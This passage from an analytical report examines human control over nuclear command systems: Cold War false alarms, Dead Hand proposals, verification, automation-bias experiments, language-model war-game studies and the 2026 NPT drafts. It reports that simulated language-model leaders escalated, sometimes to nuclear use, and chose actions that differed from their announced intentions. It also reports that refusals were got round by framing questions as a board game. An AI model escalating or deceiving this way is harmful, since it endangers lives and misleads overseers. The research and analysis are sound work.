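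A small change to the example would satisfy all five formulas. Officers at NORAD would check the sensor data and could overrule the rating, and the STRATCOM commander could reorder or reject the ranked options. In practice, the formulas therefore differ in what they require of a few officers in the minutes before the president decides, which are also the minutes military planners most want software to save.

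The best reason to protect that work is that the system could be wrong. If there had been no attack, the president would have started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the promise to China. But human control does not guarantee accuracy either. An officer who misread a radar screen could cause the same war, and none of the five formulas would forbid it.

The ranking of options matters as well as the warning. A president with a few minutes and little knowledge of the war plans is likely to look hardest at the first option, and cannot choose one that the software has left out. Su and colleagues explain that developers may have to rely on large language models to assess the consequences of a launch, because there are so few past nuclear crises to learn from. They report several studies and war games in which such models were found to be capable of contributing to escalation. It would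 be hard to argue that ranking options is not a "critical" action, though France and the United Kingdom have not said whether it is.

### What is known of military practice

The American military has described tools similar to the one in the example. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, said the command was developing "AI-enabled, human led, decision support tools" for complex, urgent situations, according to 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons*. The article criticized the military for not explaining how it planned to use the technology.

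In the same speech, Cotton said AI could automate data collection and give leaders more "decision space". He also said "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reported. Two months earlier, he had told reporters that American strategic forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations, though China and Russia may not, according to The Washington Times (2024).

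Cotton asked for research on the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. This could happen if an intelligence agency used AI to summarise troop movements and an officer repeated the summary in the emergency conference. The summary would have informed the president even though the software was not part of NC3. The French and British formula could cover this case, but the General Assembly's Resolution 80/23 might not, although its wording looks broader.

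By March 2026, STRATCOM said it was using AI tools, not just developing them. Its commander said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help to interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But the command also handles conventional strikes and electronic warfare, and the data could be anything from maintenance records to missile warnings, so the statement does not establish that AI assesses attacks or ranks options for the president.

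Other American officers have discussed a wider range of uses. The War Zone's *This Is How The Military Wants AI To Help* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, and that they also mentioned intelligence, maintenance and logistics. They said a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but that people should be "in or at least on the loop". For critical actions, keeping people only on the loop falls short of the American promise of 2022, but it may be enough for scheduling repairs.

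In his July 2026 remarks for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball quoted a US government commission's 2021 forecast that AI would automate some of the stages between a sensor and a weapon, where targeting data usually passed through a series of people. Kimball fears that the added speed will weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. Oversight of plans is easier to protect, because officers and lawyers have months to check a target list that software has proposed, but would have only minutes to check a warning from software in a crisis.

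There is little evidence on the other nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who warned that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. This is evidence that Chinese experts share the worry, but it does not show what China's forces have installed.

More is known about North Korea's plans for a leader's death, though not about its software. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution* reported that a revised policy repeats the 2022 nuclear law's call for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. But the text of North Korea's constitution that South Korea released in May 2026 lets Kim Jong Un delegate a counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026). 38 North thinks this probably just makes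 existing plans public. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) also describes delegation.

Because of delegation, "automatically" more likely refers to standing orders for officers than to a machine. If so, North Korea's plan could comply with even a strict rule against machine control. The plan would still be dangerous because officers who had lost contact with Kim might wrongly conclude that he was dead. All five formulas require a human being, but only Russia's specifies that the country's highest leaders must keep control.

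### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state that came close to automatic retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, could deliver a launch order after an attack had cut normal communications. Its command missiles could transmit the order from the air directly to individual silos.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how Perimeter fitted into the launch procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the General Staff, the armed forces' central command, would connect the political and military leaders over a secure network. If the leaders agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear suitcases, which switched on the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would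 then wait for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still choose not to retaliate.

The preliminary command also allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch itself, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the attack had eliminated both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

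Specialists disagree about whether officers at the reserve post or a machine would give the final order. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the operators had. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, which the leaders would have switched on in a dangerous period and told the enemy about, to deter an attack on themselves. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that a person would still have had to assess the situation.

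Other descriptions make Perimeter sound more automatic. RAND, an American research institute, called it an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls it "semiautomated". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation discusses an account in which one man in a hidden bunker has a launch button. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because officers in a bunker can launch missiles without orders from national leaders. Podvig's account is the most detailed of these and draws on Soviet documents.

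It is harder to know how Perimeter works today. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". An improvement could mean better radios or a smaller role for people. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that few details are public, and compares the system to American rockets that once relayed launch orders but transmitted nothing until a person decided to use them.

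Perimeter satisfies Guterres's formula if officers still make the final judgment, but an automatic mode would breach it. Russia's warning software may now matter more than Perimeter, however. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use once there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, before any explode. Podvig thinks this may be partly a way to keep enemies uncertain, and he expects the basic procedure has stayed the same. But if Russia did launch on warning, its leaders would be relying on computers for proof of an attack, whereas Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions.

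### The case for an automatic response

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that the United States might need a system that went further than Perimeter. They begin with the shrinking time leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut this to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes.

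If missiles could arrive before a president was able to respond, an enemy might hope to destroy the leadership and escape retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin considered three ways to prevent this without handing the response to AI:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, which they called "antithetical to American values".
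- It could place missiles near its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure and agreed to negotiate, but this would fail if one of them refused.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect incoming missiles, select the most fitting response from a set the president had approved in advance, and order it. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country chose.

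In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) answered that the new Russian weapons had not changed the balance much. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long route, so a president would have more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines off the American coast could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles. American missile submarines at sea would survive in any case.

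O'Brien's second objection is that the system would have unreliable data in a crisis. Go players can see every piece on the board, but an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and might destroy the satellites and communication links that the system depended on. People struggle with false or missing information too, but O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would do better. He supported using AI to sort intelligence, where it might have helped in 1962. American analysts then had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but did not connect them until after the missile crisis.

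Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man of the article. He pointed out that people also make mistakes under stress, and that the United States avoids nuclear accidents by relying on layers of checks rather than perfect individuals. An AI system would need such layers too. He expected AI's limits to shrink within a decade.

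He was right that AI would improve quickly. Better software could well answer O'Brien's doubts about handling confusing data, but it could not recover a signal from a destroyed satellite. Because real attacks are so rare, most of its alarms could also be false. Suppose a real surprise attack comes once in 1,000 years on average, and the system raises a convincing false alarm once a century. Even if it never missed a real attack, it would report about ten false attacks for each real one, so about 91% of its alarms would be wrong. No test could show that its false alarms were rare enough, because nobody could run the system unchanged for centuries.

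Extra layers would help if they failed independently, as satellites and radars are meant to. But an automatic system would lose much of the time it was meant to save if it waited for the slower radars, and would be more likely to fire by mistake if it didn't.

There are also safer ways to make retaliation certain. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, backup equipment and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also mentioned the letter of last resort, an instruction that a British prime minister writes in advance for submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the government. Like Lowther and McGiffin's system, the letter contains a decision that a leader made earlier, but the submarine's captain has to judge whether the attack has happened and can take time over it.

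The proposal shows a gap in the promise between China and the United States. A president who approved automatic responses in advance could claim to have kept control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", since a person had made it, perhaps years earlier. A narrow rule would have to require a person to decide after the warning arrives. Guterres's word "use" leaves less room for the claim, because the machine would control whether and when the weapons were fired. Cotton's statements, and the American law that calls for "positive human actions" to carry out an order, also count against such a system.

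### What other countries could check

A narrow rule would require human control only over the launch order, while a broad one would also cover the software that warns and advises the president. Neither would be easy to verify. According to an article in War on the Rocks, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments" even if every nuclear state promised human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also warns that countries may have no means of verifying such control.

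The easiest measure is a published doctrine. It lets other governments compare what a state says with its laws, budgets and exercises, but it does not prove that the state does what it says. China has published two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence since 1995, along with six reports on how it carries out the NPT, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Policies of NWSs* (2026). China also notified some countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Those countries could check the notice by observing the missile's flight, but they would have nothing to observe if a country installed new warning software.

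States could go further and declare who takes part in a decision, which sensor readings have to agree and which actions need two people. The United States has already released much of this. Under a narrow rule, a state would only have to describe how a launch order is given and confirmed. Under a broad rule, it would have to explain which computer assessments reach its leader and who can overrule them, and an enemy would want that information too.

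A declaration helps only if rivals believe it. The Soviet Union never tried to explain its cautious launch procedure to the United States, and Podvig doubts that an explanation would have worked. Its 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. Russia has a similar problem with its nuclear weapons in Belarus. It told the NPT's parties that control over them "is not transferred to anyone", but *Messages from Moscow* observes that Russia did not explain this claim and that the president of Belarus has made statements in some tension with it.

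A government can also order a review of its own command systems, as the US Congress did in the defence act for 2022. Reviewers with security clearances can read code, question officers and test how the systems behave when a sensor fails. Such a review is the most practical way to enforce a broad rule inside a country, and it could prevent accidents even if the findings stayed secret. It would do little to reassure a rival, who would have to trust the reviewers and the government that chose them.

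Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they would find destabilising, and develop standards for testing safety and reliability. In expert exchanges, engineers from two countries could compare how they test for false alarms without revealing the radar data they use. They could also agree on what counts as human approval, so that neither government later accuses the other of breaking a promise the two had understood differently. These exchanges would not allow either government to verify what the other had installed.

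Inspecting the software itself would provide the most evidence, but it is the least likely measure. Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted missiles and launchers, which are large, slow to build and often visible from space. Software is harder to inspect because two identical computers can run different programs. To find out what a warning system does, inspectors would have to run it on realistic data, which would show them which signals it misses or mistakes for an attack. A government would be very unlikely to let a rival learn this. Yet Mennesson and Harjani consider checks on the integrity of AI in NC3 critical to confidence in its performance, because the systems are isolated and opaque by design.

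Inspectors could avoid reading the code by taking a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint on the next visit would show that this copy was the approved one, but not that the military had used it between visits or would use it in a crisis. Engineers might need only minutes to install a new version or change a setting from "ask an officer" to "inform the president". This problem grows as the American command system moves from analogue to digital equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) says this change brings speed and resilience but also unprecedented vulnerabilities.

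AI makes checking even harder. A trained model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers learned from data, and inspectors cannot tell from reading them how the model will react to an unusual radar picture. Developers can also change its behaviour by retraining it while the rest of the program stays the same, so inspectors would have to repeat their tests after every update.

A 1994 agreement shows why promises about computer settings offer little assurance. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming American and Russian long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify this, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. Non-targeting is a goodwill gesture that military planners cannot safely rely on, though Russia still lists it among the measures it will continue, according to *Messages from Moscow*.

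A narrow rule is easier to check because a state can build the human step into equipment. It could show visitors that its launch transmitter works only when two people turn keys, and that no cable connects the transmitter to the warning computers. The visitors would not need to see any code, but they could not rule out a hidden second route. Perimeter, for example, was built to bypass the normal chain of command.

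No such equipment could prove that a state was following a broad rule. Inspectors might confirm that an officer sits between the warning system and the president and has a button marked "reject". But to know whether the officer controls the assessment, they would need to learn how much time and independent information the officer has, and how often anyone presses the button. Governments could still adopt a broad rule and enforce it through their own reviews, and give foreign inspectors evidence only about the launch order.

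## Whether a person in the chain of command keeps real control

A state can build launch equipment that works only when two people turn their keys. But those people, and the leader who gives them the order, may be relying only on a computer's output. How much they control depends on how well they can catch the computer's mistakes. The best evidence on that comes from Cold War false alarms and experiments on how people treat a machine's advice.

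### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, got a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom rang back and said it was 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. This account is from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary, as quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

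During a test of NORAD's computers, a simulated Soviet attack somehow appeared on the live warning display. Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* does too. The National Security Archive considers this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault. The false attack also appeared on displays in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

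This was one of at least five American false alarms in about eight months. On 3 October 1979 a warning system had reported a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Three more followed in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June alarms on a 46-cent chip that put the digit 2 in place of zeros in routine messages, so screens showed 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, then commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

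The Soviet Union had its own alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow when the system reported one American missile and then four more. According to RFE/RL, he was under orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

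Petrov decided the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. He later told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and that people do not start a war with only five missiles, according to an account held by the National Security Archive. Physics Today reports that he also distrusted the satellite system and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as a launch, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Stanislav Petrov*.

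Both cases suggest that a person who questions a computer's warning, and has something to check it against, can stop an error from going further. But neither Brzezinski nor Petrov had the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a promise that covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" would not keep humans in roles like theirs.

The cases are weaker evidence for human intuition. Petrov's belief that a real attack would be massive helped because the satellites reported only five missiles. If he had applied it to the American screens in 1979, which showed 2,200, he would have concluded that the attack was real. Brzezinski did believe the attack was real, and Gates writes that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He changed his mind because of sensors the fault had not affected, and a computer could also have checked the display against them.

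It is also uncertain how close either alarm came to starting a war. If Podvig's account of the launch procedure is right, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating and might well have held back even if Petrov had reported an attack. Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false alerts could happen again but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. He argued that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been worse.

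The safe outcomes of past alarms do not prove that the safeguards are reliable. Even if the safeguards had a 10% chance of failing at each alarm, five alarms in a row would end safely 59% of the time.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because real attacks are so rare, most warnings could be false even if an officer checks them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack occurs in one of every million hours, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. There would then be an attack about every 114 years and a false alarm about every 14 months.

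Over 100 million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. An officer who knew only that the alarm had sounded should still think an attack very unlikely.

An officer between the system and the leader could screen out false alarms. Out of 100 false alarms, an officer who judges independently might catch 90 and pass on 10, while one who defers to the machine might catch 50 and pass on 50. A human is in the loop in both cases, but the deferential officer would send the leader five times as many false warnings.

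| What reaches the leader | Real warnings | False warnings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm from one system | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Alarms passed on by a deferential officer | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Alarms passed on by an independent officer | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Alarms on which two independent systems agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |

The table covers 100 million periods and assumes that neither officer ever rejects a warning of a real attack. Even with this generous assumption, about ten of every eleven warnings the independent officer approved would be false, so a leader who took that approval as proof of an attack would usually be wrong.

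A second system of the same quality would help far more if it failed for different reasons. Both systems would then give a false alarm in the same period only once in 100 million periods. This is why the United States compares satellite data with radar. People have the best chance of catching an error when they can consult a source that does not share it. In November 1979, screens at three command posts showed the same false attack. An officer could have taken the matching screens as confirmation, although a single fault at NORAD had caused them all.

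### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Experiments give some idea of how often people defer to software. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants decided whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds.

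In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. These rates include cases where the advice was good and switching was sensible.

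In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

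Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Both are far below the 50% assumed for the deferential officer above, but the comparison is loose because the participants could see the aircraft, whereas a warning officer cannot see the missiles.

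Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice. They failed to switch after correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. This measure is crude, because people may keep an answer out of confidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the software. Still, the cadets' advantage in resisting bad advice did not extend to accepting good advice.

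Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' advantage, but the study could not establish it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of their practice answers right against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, by which time AI was more familiar. Neither experiment put lives at stake or tested errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

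In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more errors of automation bias when software is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is worrying for nuclear warning, because officers whose system had been right every day for years would have little reason to keep checking it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Software that proposes options could also mislead a leader by favouring escalation. Researchers have studied this by having large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders or advise them in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

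In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models, which are now long out of date, escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession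 or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models reached it three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider nuclear campaign.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This might be relevant to nuclear warning, where the deadline is real, but Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

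Two studies from August 2026 used single questions instead of long games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put many versions of them to eight models. They asked each version five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a country that could not retaliate.

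| Study | Models | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Eight countries over 14 turns | Rare |
| Payne | 3 | 21 two-player games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | Multiple-choice questions on 76 escalation scenarios | Under 2% of answers for every model |
| Touchent | 9 | One move against a defenceless opponent | 0% to 100%, depending on model, scenario and language |

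All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and how restrained it appeared depended on the test. It launched in at least 93% of runs under each condition in Touchent's study, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues.

The rules explain much of the difference. Touchent designed the contest so that launching always won and carried no risk, and presented it as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. In Payne's games, the player who chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a player with enough territory won, so a model that escalated was partly playing well. Jensen and colleagues did not reward escalation in this way.

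These results are weak evidence about any system a military has deployed. A military would supply its own data, instructions and limits, and software that classifies missile warnings may not be a language model. In most of these games, the models also acted as leaders, with no officer or president to reject their choices. None of the four studies had people play the same scenarios, so they cannot show whether human leaders would have been more cautious.

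The models' inconsistency is the most important finding for human control. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A president who asked such a system once would see a single recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The military could reduce this problem by running the software many times and showing how much the answers varied.

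The wording of a question also affects what a model recommends. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of Touchent's runs in English and 17% of those in Japanese. Officers who had tested a system in one language, or with one style of question, could not assume it would behave the same way in another.

### The case for relying more on software

People can also cause disasters by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its assessment.

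The opposite mistake has also occurred. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to the practice of leaving the system on automatic settings.

AI might catch attacks that existing systems would miss and reduce false alarms. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop Again* that an enemy would then have less hope that a surprise strike would succeed. Opponents of automation reply that Petrov correctly judged the computer's warning to be false, and that automated systems have failed in many other settings.

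To compare the two arguments using the earlier figures, suppose that better software cut false alarms to a tenth, but officers trusted it so much that they caught only 50% of the rest instead of 90%. The leader would then receive half as many false warnings as before. If the software only halved the false alarms, the leader would receive two and a half times as many as before. On these assumptions, the software would have to cut false alarms to less than a fifth of their original number for the leader to receive fewer false warnings.

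Advocates of AI are right that a large enough improvement could outweigh a weaker human check. But it would be hard to know whether a new system had improved that much, and officers might stop checking without anyone noticing until a serious false alarm got past them.

Better analysis could also give people more time. In 1979 Brzezinski waited several minutes for Odom to find out what the other sensors showed. A program that compared the sensor readings in seconds might have exposed the error before the first call.

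### What would make control real

People need enough time to find out whether an alarm is real. Petrov took 23 minutes to be certain, whereas an American president might have less than ten to decide. Faster software can help a little, but a government would gain much more time by planning to retaliate only after confirming nuclear explosions.

The people who assess a warning also need information that the software has not interpreted. An officer who sees only "attack likely, 97%" has no basis for accepting or rejecting the number. The officer should be able to check the sensor readings, including some from a system that the program does not use. Kahn and colleagues report that people resist automation bias best when a system's design makes them verify the output themselves, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely.

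Officers could record their own judgement before they see the computer's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. The leader, who has no time to study radar data, should at least hear which independent sensors agree and how often the system has been wrong.

Training should include convincing false alarms, because officers who see only correct warnings learn to accept them. Some should look like a massive attack, so officers don't rely on Petrov's assumption that a false alarm will be small. Training should also include scenarios in which the attack is real but officers are tempted to dismiss the warning, since the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The military should run these exercises on separate equipment, because the November 1979 false alarm came from an exercise program that got into the live system.

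Officers also have to be free to say no. Petrov went against his orders, and a system that depends on disobedience is a poor safeguard. If officers risk punishment for holding back a false warning but not for passing it on, passing it on is safer for them. The rules should therefore let officers reject a warning they do not believe, and protect them if they make an honest mistake. The process should also stop if they do not respond, because if it goes ahead unless someone objects, an officer who hesitates loses the chance to decide.

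This freedom is most useful to the people who assess the warning, since launch crews have little basis for refusing an order. The president also needs a real alternative, and any list of options that software prepares should include waiting for more evidence.

The main objection to letting officers refuse is that one might reject a warning of a real attack. That would be a terrible mistake, but a country whose submarines survived could still retaliate, whereas it could not call back missiles fired because of a false alarm.

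## What the Review Conference did with the request

Guterres wanted the NPT's parties to commit jointly to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. For about two weeks in May 2026, the draft of their outcome document included a sentence making that commitment. The conference's president removed it the day before the meeting ended, and the parties then failed to agree on any outcome document.

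These events are relevant to whether the NPT is a suitable place for a rule on human control. Governments disagree about this and, separately, about what the rule should cover.

### Five drafts

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the conference and was responsible for the drafts. He circulated the first, known as the zero draft, on 6 May, leaving more than two weeks for negotiation.

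Two unofficial comparisons, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), reproduce the paragraph on human control from the first three drafts. Where observers quoted parts of that paragraph at the time, the wording matches. In *One Day To Go* (2026), the nuclear specialist Hassan Elbahtimy described the fourth draft on the day it appeared. The United Nations compared the first draft with the last, which it calls Rev.4 and some observers call CRP.4.

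| Draft | Date | Human control | Emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Measures to reduce the risks, without naming AI |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", at all times | The same, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | As in Rev.1, but "full and effective" | AI still named, benefits added |
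| Rev.3 | 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | Nothing | As in Rev.3 |

Viet's first version was broader than Guterres's request because it covered the weapons themselves and not only their use, much like the principle Guterres had proposed to the Security Council in 2023. Viet also wanted the parties to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" on the subject, but he did not specify who had to maintain control.

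Many states supported the sentence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon States to keep effective human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command.

In Rev.1, Viet met the second request by naming AI. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes this change to pressure from several states. He only partly met the first request. The sentence now covered decisions to employ nuclear weapons but no longer the weapons as a whole, and it still did not say whose duty it was to maintain human control. He also added a clause welcoming the statements nuclear-weapon States had already made on the subject.

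The phrase "control and involvement" comes from the 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States, which applies it to every action critical to informing or executing a leader's decision. Viet borrowed the phrase without that scope, so Rev.1 came closer to what China and the United States had agreed in 2024, and would probably have let software warn a president of an attack without human checks.

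The narrower sentence had a better chance of acceptance. All five nuclear-weapon States had already made some statement about keeping people in charge, so Viet was asking them to jointly repeat roughly what each had said, and offering them credit for it.

Rev.2 was slightly stronger on control and weaker on the rest. According to the second *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, Viet removed two examples of the risks from new technology: the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference with command and communications. He added the aim of making the most of the technology's benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation. This partly met the objection of the three Western nuclear powers, who had voted against Resolution 80/23 because it included too little about AI's benefits. But they had presumably also meant benefits to their own command systems, which Viet did not mention.

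In another paragraph of Rev.2, Viet suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states agree on steps to prevent nuclear war, including "procedures to increase the time available for decision-making" and the lowest feasible levels of alert. This could have done as much for human control as the sentence about it, because a president judging a warning of attack would gain more from extra time than from a general promise to stay in control.

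On 21 May Viet deleted all mention of human control. Elbahtimy reports that the only related text left was a reference to discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, as one item in a list of ways to reduce risk. Viet also dropped the requirement that the five nuclear-weapon states agree on measures to prevent nuclear war. He only called on them to "explore voluntary measures", and added that no single set suits every case. The earlier drafts would have had all the parties discuss the new technologies, but Rev.3 seems to have left this mainly to the five.

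Viet was cutting the whole document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, so he might have shortened the paragraph even if nobody had opposed it. But he kept a reference to emerging technologies and could easily have added a few words about human control to it. The complete removal of human control from the text suggests that somebody objected to the idea itself.

### Who supported the sentence and who opposed it

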